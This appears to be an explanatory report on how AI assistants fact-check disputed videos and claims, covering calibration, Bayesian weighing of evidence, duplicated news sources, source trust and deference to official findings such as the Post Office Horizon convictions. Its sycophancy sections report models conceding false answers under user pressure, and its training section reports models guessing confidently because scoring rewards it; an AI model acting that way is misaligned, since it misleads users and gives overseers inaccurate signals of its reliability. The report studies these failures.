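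We do not know how often assistants reject genuine recordings. NewsGuard used only fakes, and fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, so neither test gave assistants many chances to make this error. A fair test would mix real and fake clips and report both error rates, as Shykula and colleagues did with human participants, who called about a quarter of the real clips fake. Future assistants could easily score better on NewsGuard's test by becoming more suspicious, which would leave the public no better informed.

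### What people ask assistants to check

Incorrect rejections matter partly because many of the claims people ask about are true, as Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?*. They collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check another post, and used a language model to classify Grok's answers. Excluding deleted posts and replies left 19,042 checked posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict. Grok judged 51.4 percent of them true.

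This figure depends on Grok's verdicts, which are often wrong. Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity check a sample of 600 cases. When Perplexity could reach a verdict, it matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts would have put the share of true posts at 50.2 percent, little changed because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The estimate that about half of the doubted posts are true is thus more reliable than any single verdict, although the two assistants may make some of the same mistakes.

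Few other services confirm true claims. Across 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8 percent of verdicts were "true". In Wack and Warren's sample, Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts, but X's rules do not allow it to display such notes. An assistant may therefore be the only service that gives a direct answer to someone who doubts a genuine report. Assistants also respond fastest. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

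Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. This makes it hard for users to tell whether an answer is based on a good report or on nothing.

Only 5 percent of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was authentic. Almost 90 percent were about a stated fact, and most of the rest were about whether someone had said something. The share about recordings is probably higher in reality, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", a natural question to ask about a video. Even so, assistants clearly deal with far more disputes over statements than over recordings, and a test on Sora videos provides little evidence of how they handle statements.

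In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classified 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that users asked it to verify something in 17.8 percent of them. More than three-quarters of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once, and its replies usually reached small audiences. One wrong reply probably misleads only a few people, but Grok gives so many replies that its errors could mislead many people in total.

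### Agreement with human fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared assistants' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Its figures have changed between versions. In the February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a September version, which has two more authors and used 188 posts. In that version, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

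The newer figures remove most of the gap between Grok and the professionals, but more than half of that change came from the professionals agreeing less with one another on the larger sample. Because the professionals agree on only about three posts in five, many of the posts must be hard to grade, and an assistant that disagrees with one professional may agree with another. The 57.9 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often Grok was right.

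The two assistants in the study, Grok and Perplexity, also disagreed with each other. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. For 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so one of them must have been badly wrong.

Their answers can nevertheless change what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an assistant's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The gain in accuracy presumably depends on the fact-checks being mostly right, and a confident wrong answer might make beliefs less accurate by just as much.

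The September version reports 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, another working paper found that people wrote fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than the earlier trend would predict. If assistants lead people to check fewer claims themselves, the assistants may have fewer human-written corrections to rely on.

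### Do newer models do better?

Older models needed a lot of help to check claims. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had graded on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each model by how well its grades matched PolitiFact's, with 1 being perfect. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Letting a model reason at length before answering barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

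Scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model given the right summary only had to copy that verdict. The result shows that assistants can use a reliable answer they are given, but not that they can work one out from raw evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that most of these claims were old and that the models might do worse on breaking news.

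NewsGuard regularly audits how often AI assistants repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading assistants did so 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28 percent for 11 assistants, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January audit used only ten false claims, so the drop from 35 percent may reflect which claims NewsGuard happened to choose.

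A test in August 2026 had a more encouraging result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025, and put them to six assistants and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every assistant caught the false premise when the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine.

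The assistants debunked most of the other stories too, and were less likely than the search engines to pass on a falsehood without challenging it. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These summaries reach people who never chose to ask an assistant. The false stories had been around for a few weeks to eight months, which gave journalists time to refute them. The test is therefore good evidence that assistants had become better at finding and using such refutations, but weaker evidence about what they would say on the day a story first appears.

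Recent models still often disagree about less well-documented claims. Particle News summarises a study in which Lenz Research asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without search, to grade 1,000 user-submitted claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. The five systems were unanimous on only 328 claims. On about 343, their grades were at least two steps apart, such as true and misleading, so at least one system must have been clearly wrong on about a third of the claims. A user who asks only one assistant would not see that others disagree.

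Video remains much harder than text, even with search. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 222 manipulated videos in June 2026. Professional editors made some by cutting, reordering or combining real footage. The researchers made the others by using AI to swap a face, change an object or insert an invented scene. Each model studied frames from the video, searched the web for related footage, compared the two and searched again if it needed more evidence. It then had to explain what was false, which is harder than answering "real" or "fake".

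The best model, GPT-5.5, found 61 percent of the false details and fully explained 43 percent of the videos. It did very well on videos that misused real footage. For example, it found 99 percent of the false details in videos that used footage from elsewhere to exaggerate or play down an event. When the picture had been altered with AI, GPT-5.5 found between 11 and 17 percent of the false details, depending on the type of alteration. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, found between 0 and 11 percent.

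These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary fakes. Yu and colleagues kept an AI-altered video only if both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to spot the manipulation by looking at it, which excluded the easy cases. But an assistant may not do as much repeated searching and comparing for someone who types a quick question. Yu and colleagues also found that the models often stopped searching too early or attributed AI-made content to ordinary editing.

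Companies have released stronger models since June, so the exact failure rates are already dated. The underlying weakness may last longer, since better generators leave fewer visible mistakes for any model to find. An assistant can make up for this by searching when the original footage or a good report is online. For a new clip from a single source, it may have nothing to compare the clip to, so the accurate answer will often be that it can't tell.

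## How sure should an assistant say it is?

An assistant often can't tell whether a new clip is real, but it can often still give a useful estimate of the chance that the clip is fake. Someone who sees a video of a minister taking a bribe will want to know whether that chance is nearer 5 percent or 60 percent, and "I can't tell" leaves that out.

### How to score stated confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated assistant gives many claims a 70 percent chance of being true, about 70 percent of them will be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30 percent of the days forecast to have a 30 percent chance of rain.

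The Brier score is a common way to grade such estimates. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Habitual hedging and overconfidence both make an assistant's probability estimates less accurate. If 70 of 100 claims are true, an assistant that says 70 percent every time gets a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. If it says 50 percent every time, it scores 0.25, and if it says 95 percent, it scores about 0.27.

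The same holds for any single claim. If a claim has probability q of being true and the assistant says p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the uncertainty, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second term depends only on how uncertain the claim is. So an assistant does best, on average, by giving its honest estimate.

Good calibration isn't enough to make an assistant useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, which does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that says 70 percent for each of 100 claims, 70 of which are true, has this problem. Suppose another assistant gives 90 percent to 60 of those claims, of which 54 are true, and 40 percent to the other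 40, of which 16 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its users learn which claims to doubt, and its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.21 (lower is better).

### One disputed video, worked through

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. If the video of the minister has a 10 percent chance of being fake before any checks, then of 1,000 videos like it, 100 are fake and 900 are real. The 10 percent and all the rates below are assumptions for this example.

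Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real videos, and it checks 100 fakes and 900 real videos. It will flag 90 fakes and 45 real videos, so a flagged video has a 67 percent chance of being fake (90 of 135). That chance is lower than the 90 percent detection rate because real videos are much more common than fakes in this example.

The table gives the same calculation for four pieces of evidence, starting from 10 percent each time.

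| Evidence | Probability if fake | Probability if real | Fake and real videos with this evidence, per 1,000 | Chance of fakery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector raises an alarm | 90% | 5% | 90 and 45 | 67% |
| A weaker tool finds nothing | 90% | 98% | 90 and 882 | About 9% |
| The minister denies it | 100% | 80% | 100 and 720 | About 12% |
| An independent second recording turns up | 1% | 50% | 1 and 450 | About 0.2% |

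A clean result from the weaker tool hardly matters because the tool misses 90 percent of fakes, about the same share of unmarked Sora videos that ChatGPT missed in NewsGuard's test. The minister's denial hardly matters either, since most guilty ministers would also deny it. A second recording would matter far more than any of the other evidence, but if nobody finds one, the chance of fakery rises only to 18 percent, because half of real events in this example have no second recording.

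The estimated chance that a clip is fake before the detector is run also makes a large difference. The same alarm raises a 1 percent chance to 15 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 95 percent. A clip from a broadcaster that names its camera operator deserves a lower starting estimate than one from an anonymous account. An assistant that gives a percentage should therefore state the starting estimate it used.

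This example also shows why an assistant should distinguish "possible" from "likely". It is possible that the video is fake whether the chance is 0.2 percent or 67 percent. "This could be AI-generated" is true of almost any clip, so it tells the user very little. It may also help a liar, because the same reminder about fakes won politicians support in some of the American experiments.

### When several reports come from one source

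An assistant can combine evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios. The odds that the video is fake start at 1 to 9. The detector alarm is 18 times as likely for a fake as for a real video, and the second recording is 0.02 times as likely. The second recording outweighs the alarm, so the odds fall to 1/9 × 18 × 0.02 = 0.04, or about a 4 percent chance that the video is fake.

This only works if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the video is fake. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm. Multiplying the odds by 18 again would give a 97 percent chance that the video is fake. But if both detectors learned from the same clips, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second always repeats the first, its alarm adds no information and the chance is still 67 percent.

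News reports have the same problem, because outlets often reprint one another's work. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed content. Ten such articles about a video may all rely on one reporter's phone call.

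Some models treat these copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, with one or more news reports supporting each claim. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after one report.

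Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims after three identical reports, but none when told in a note that all three were reprints of one agency story. The note had almost no effect on the two small models. However, an assistant searching the web won't usually find such a note, and AI rewriting makes copies harder to recognise. Software that compares wording caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

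These models are now old, and newer ones can follow an instruction to count each source only once. But that rule can throw away evidence. Three reporters who attend the same press conference share a source, yet each may notice something the others missed. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 percent of the time. Exact copies are worth one, reports with moderately related errors (a correlation of 0.3) are worth 1.7, and reports with unrelated errors are worth three.

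Shao and colleagues then told models to count each source once. When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when reports were exact copies but made them worse when the reports' errors were unrelated. An assistant needs to find out how each report got its information before deciding how much evidence it adds.

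### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25 percent would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

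Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, and many of its confident answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was, if anything, underconfident. Some questions were about facts the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these, the better models typically gave 25 percent confidence, although they guessed right more often than that.

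A model can also improve its Brier score by knowing more answers, so these scores don't measure calibration alone. The questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles and exact words from books, which are very different from questions about a disputed video. It is still encouraging that the best models could state their confidence about as well as a careful person.

A test that penalized wrong answers had a less encouraging result. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 obscure factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions stated how much credit a model would get for declining to answer. In one version, declining was worth 75 percent of a correct answer, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 75 percent sure. The models declined more often as the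 credit rose, but at 75 and 90 percent, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

One test required models to state their confidence as a number, and the other required them to decline to answer when their confidence was low. An assistant could do well on the first and still give a firm verdict on a video when it should have declined.

A model's internal workings may also indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, but their stated confidence barely followed it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so the company that runs an assistant could use it but an ordinary user could not.

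### Why training can reward guessing

A language model first learns to predict the next word, which is fairly good for calibration because overconfidence makes its predictions worse. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage. Kalai and colleagues note that it became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

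One likely cause is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain points by guessing but never lose any. On the set of obscure factual questions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the model that gives people more wrong answers.

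*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies a second cause. The people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model can earn better ratings by sounding sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering gains a model points on average only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of three points gives a threshold of 75 percent, and a penalty of nine gives 90 percent. Developers could apply this to disputed recordings by setting a high threshold for calling a clip fake, because wrongly rejecting a genuine recording can help someone escape blame. With a 90 percent threshold, an assistant that is 80 percent sure a clip is fake would give that estimate without declaring the clip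 fake.

### How wording and pressure change the answer

People who ask about a disputed video often already have a view, and they may state it in the question or argue with the answer. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users more than the evidence justifies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as a mistake in weighing evidence, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion.

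If people insist that a clip is fake about as often when it is real as when it is fake, their insistence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change the assistant's confidence that the clip is real. But if a user says the café in the clip was closed that day, the assistant should check this and change its answer if it is true.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how often eight recent models give in to pressure. They asked each model 200 questions with its extended reasoning switched off, then pushed their own answer three times. The models ended up accepting a false answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles that required combining many clues.

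Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't work out the answer. On the hard puzzles, models conceded 3.5 percent of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle without pressure, and 35.5 percent of the time when they couldn't. An assistant that has found no reports about a new clip is in much the same position as a model that can't solve the puzzle.

Models differed widely on questions whose answers nobody could check. When users pressed a model to accept an exact figure for something nobody had measured, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never accepted it, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6 percent of conversations. On contested policies, the share of conversations in which a model endorsed the user's position ranged from 0.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 51.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Whether an assistant confirms what a person already thinks can therefore depend on which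 assistant they choose.

Clever arguments and emotional appeals worked no better than simple repetition, and 84 percent of the final concessions first appeared after the first push. With reasoning set to maximum, the two models that Yang and colleagues retested never gave in on the puzzles. This makes sense because a puzzle includes all the clues, but more reasoning can't supply missing footage, so it may help less with a disputed clip. The models also had no web search, which an assistant could use to check what a user says.

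Even a mild challenge can change a model's answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, and pressing a false claim changed 15 to 34 percent. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), models' answers shifted with how confidently the user worded a premise, even though the facts stayed the same.

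But a changed answer is sometimes a better one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions without giving them new information. One of them, Qwen3-4B, became slightly less accurate when limited to a short reply. When allowed a long reply, it changed 13.6 percent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66.0 to 71.7 percent. At those rates, a challenge would raise a model's accuracy if it started below 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or about 76 percent, and lower it if it started above that.

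This makes sycophancy hard to remove without side effects. Reducing it may make models less responsive to any information in a conversation, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In *SWAYed by False Premises*, simply telling models not to be sycophantic sometimes made the problem worse, while prompting them to reason through counterfactuals nearly eliminated it in most cases. Users can help by asking "Is this video real?" instead of "This is fake, isn't it?"

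An assistant can also stick to the right answer but express it badly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often bury a correction among affirming, indirect phrases, and that a correction's wording is related to how well it works. An assistant that opens with "You're right to be suspicious" before explaining that a video is genuine may leave the user with the wrong impression.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

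An assistant that searches the web has to decide how much to trust each page. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, give more weight to reliable news sites. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, then told it that a named site had given a different number. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whether the site was reliable or not. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at recognising accurate claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

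Asking a model to rate the site first raised the correlation with reliability slightly, to about 0.09. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, but the models only partly used them when revising their answers.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in newer models. They wrote short scenarios in which two sources disagreed, and included each source's track record. In one test they swapped the two records and measured how much this changed the model's choice. In another they varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for six of the 13 models.

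| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify which source had the better track record, but that track record had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choice and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-5.4 responded mainly to independent evidence, which GPT-6 Sol almost ignored. Two assistants could therefore read the same pages about a disputed video and reach opposite conclusions. When a trusted record settled the dispute, these differences nearly vanished, and all six models were right at least 96 percent of the time. Giving two Qwen models an explicit rule for weighing evidence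 made them rely much more on a source's track record.

Models can favour official sources without evidence that those sources are reliable. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 older open models conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Since the invented agencies had no record, the models were responding only to the type of source. That may be a reasonable starting point, but how much trust an agency deserves depends on its record. Repeating a less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. Most of the models also rarely chose "can't be answered", although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

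### What a good answer contains

An answer about a disputed recording or claim should cover what is established, what is in dispute, how likely each reading is, what would change the estimate, and when the assistant last checked. For Netanyahu's café video, it might have read:

> The café posted its own pictures of the visit on the same day, and Reuters matched the interior to older photos. Detection tools disagree about whether the clip contains signs of AI. The clip is very likely genuine, and I put the chance that it is fake at about 1 percent. Evidence that the café's pictures were forged would change my estimate. I last searched at 6 p.m. on 16 March.

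An assistant should state the established facts first, each with its source, so that the reader can check them. Grok's answers on X usually lacked a source. An assistant should also check whether its sources are independent. If the café had only reposted the prime minister's video, its post would have added almost no evidence.

The assistant should say exactly what is in dispute. In this case it is the clip's authenticity, but in others it is the caption or the event itself. Someone who asks "is this real?" about the backpack photograph from Minab also needs to learn that the strike happened.

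An assistant should say how likely each reading is, in words and preferably also as a number or a range. The 1 percent in the example is a judgement, and an assistant shouldn't give a figure like 1.3 percent when its starting assumption was a guess. It should say so when the evidence is balanced, but it shouldn't describe a 1 percent possibility and a 99 percent one as two sides of an open debate.

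If an assistant names the evidence that would change its estimate, such as the original file or a second recording from another angle, the user knows what to look for. The assistant can also apply this standard when the user pushes back. It should revise its estimate if the user offers that kind of evidence, but not if they only repeat their view.

The time of the last check matters most in the first hours after an event. A fact-check published at noon can make an assistant's answer from the morning out of date. People also share screenshots of an assistant's answers, and a date and time in the text shows later readers how old the answer is.

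## When should an assistant accept an official finding?

An assistant that looks for evidence about a disputed event often finds that an official body has already reached a conclusion. A court may have convicted someone, or a ministry may have published the results of an inquiry. Deference means accepting such a finding because of who reached it and how, without checking the underlying evidence. Everyone defers much of the time, because nobody can rerun every trial. But the amount of deference an official finding deserves ranges from a lot to almost none.

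### A binding decision can still be wrong

Suppose a court convicts a shopkeeper of theft, and a user asks an assistant whether she did it. The conviction settles whether the prison may hold her, but it is only evidence that she took the money. An assistant that replies "yes, a court convicted her" has answered a legal question instead of the factual one the user asked.

*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) explains how a decision can bind people who correctly think it mistaken. In Estlund's view, knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment a patient needs, but the right to carry it out comes mainly from the patient's consent. Fairness isn't enough either, since a fair coin flip could not justify sending someone to prison. A trial differs because testimony, cross-examination and discussion among jurors give it some tendency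 to reach the truth.

Estlund holds that a procedure can bind people, within limits, if it does better than chance and if all reasonable points of view can accept that it does. On this view, a jailer acts wrongly if he frees a prisoner because he privately thinks she is innocent, and so does a vigilante who punishes someone the jury acquitted. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* distinguishes two things that such a procedure is supposed to provide: legitimacy, which makes it permissible for the state to enforce a decision, and authority, which gives other people a duty to obey it.

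Most people never consented to the authority of a jury system. Estlund argues that refusing consent to a decent one would be wrong, and that nobody can escape a duty by wrongly refusing. The second claim is open to doubt, since someone who wrongly refuses to sign a contract is not normally bound by it. Estlund accepts that the principle fails in some settings but thinks it is plausible for authority.

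The procedure needs only modest accuracy. Some theorists have hoped for much more because of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If each person is slightly more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of a large enough group is nearly always right. With 1,000 people who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 73 percent of the time, although Estlund says it would almost certainly be right. It would take about 10,000 people to reach 98 percent. Estlund does not rely on the theorem, though. Many political choices have more than two options, and people who share a prejudice can do worse than chance.

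A modestly accurate procedure can bind people without giving them strong reason to change their minds. Estlund makes this point about anyone with better information. An assistant can therefore tell a user that a ruling stands and that people must obey it, while also saying that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. It should also make clear what the ruling decided. A jury that convicts only when it is at least 95 percent sure should acquit a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty, so an acquittal is not a finding of innocence.

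### What an official statement is worth as evidence

Official statements have likelihood ratios, just as recordings do. The table compares two imaginary bodies that both announced that a claim X is true.

| | Says X when X is true | Says X when X is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance of X, if 50% before | Chance of X, if 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful body | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 83% |
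| Self-protective body | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |

Both bodies are equally dependable when X is true and differ only when X is false. The self-protective body's announcement is almost no evidence for X, because that body would have announced X even if X were false.

An assistant could use cases that other evidence later settled to estimate how often an official body denies fault, both when it is at fault and when it isn't. Suppose video footage settled 40 complaints against a police force. Officers were at fault in 20 of them, and the force had at first denied fault in 18 of those. It had also denied fault in 19 of the 20 cases where officers were not at fault. Because the force denied fault almost as often when its officers were at fault as when they weren't, its next denial should barely change anyone's mind. Forty cases give only a rough estimate, though, and complaints that end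 up on video may not be typical.

The ratio also depends on the subject. A government may publish accurate rainfall figures and still deny every accusation against its army. An assistant that gives each institution a single reliability score will trust some of the institution's statements too much and others too little.

An official body's admission of fault can be strong evidence even when its denials are worthless. If a police force admits fault in 5 percent of the cases where it is at fault, and in only 0.1 percent of those where it isn't, an admission is 50 times as likely when the force is at fault.

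### Choosing between experts who disagree

Official bodies often contradict one another, and most users can't judge the technical evidence themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider each expert's arguments, credentials, and track record, how many other experts agree with each, and whether either has a motive to mislead.

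Novices can sometimes learn from an argument they can't fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that suggests the first knows more, although a polished speaker can give the same impression without the knowledge. Motives are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

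Goldman thinks past accuracy may be a novice's best guide to which experts to trust. Novices can sometimes check an expert's old answers without having the expertise themselves, because facts that only experts can know at one time may later become obvious to everyone. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

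Several experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one, just as reprints of a news report add nothing to the original. Goldman shows that a second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a ministry repeats an army's account 80 percent of the time, whether or not the account is true. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/80, or 1, and adds no evidence. If the ministry instead investigates, and agrees with 90 percent of true accounts but only 30 percent of false ones, its agreement triples the odds that the account is true.

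*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and doubts that weighing up experts in this way will reliably give a novice a better justified judgement. An assistant is in a better position than most novices, since it can read a 400-page report and compare it with earlier ones in minutes. But in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model could identify the source with the better track record and still gave that record no weight.

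### Signs of a procedure worth deferring to

When nobody has counted a body's past errors, an assistant can look at the body's procedure. The two bodies in the table differ only when X is false, which suggests that a good procedure makes a false finding less likely, or makes it likely that someone will expose it.

Independence matters because a body that gains nothing from a particular finding has less reason to announce it regardless of the facts. Penalties for lying, if enforced, also reduce the temptation to announce a false one. But an independent and honest investigator can still make mistakes. Published records let outsiders find them, and a right of open challenge lets the people with the strongest motive to look, such as a defendant or a losing candidate, make the body respond.

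If an official body has a record of admitting its errors, its denials of error are some evidence that it was right. An office that has corrected no mistakes in ten years may have no way of discovering them, so it isn't necessarily more reliable than one that has corrected three.

Each of these signs can exist on paper and fail in practice, as happened in the British Post Office scandal.

### The Post Office and its computer

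In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that used Horizon data.

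Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it didn't. Sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, but the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was sound. In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

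By the signs above, the Post Office's accusations deserved little deference. It was the alleged victim of the thefts, the investigator and, in most cases, the prosecutor. It withheld records and admitted almost nothing. Witnesses faced penalties for lying under oath, but nobody enforced them at the time. The courts were independent and let defendants challenge the evidence, which would normally justify much more trust, but that right did little for defendants who couldn't see the error logs.

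Goldman's argument about agreement explains why the growing number of convictions proved so little. If a court is about as likely to convict on a false shortfall as on a real one, its verdict adds no evidence to the computer's output, and hundreds of such verdicts still amount to one source.

An assistant that was asked about one of these convictions in 2012 could not have known that the sub-postmaster was innocent. But it could have explained that the court had convicted her, that the case depended on Horizon, and that other sub-postmasters were reporting unexplained shortfalls. An assistant that only repeated the verdict would have made it harder for her to persuade anyone to re-examine her case.

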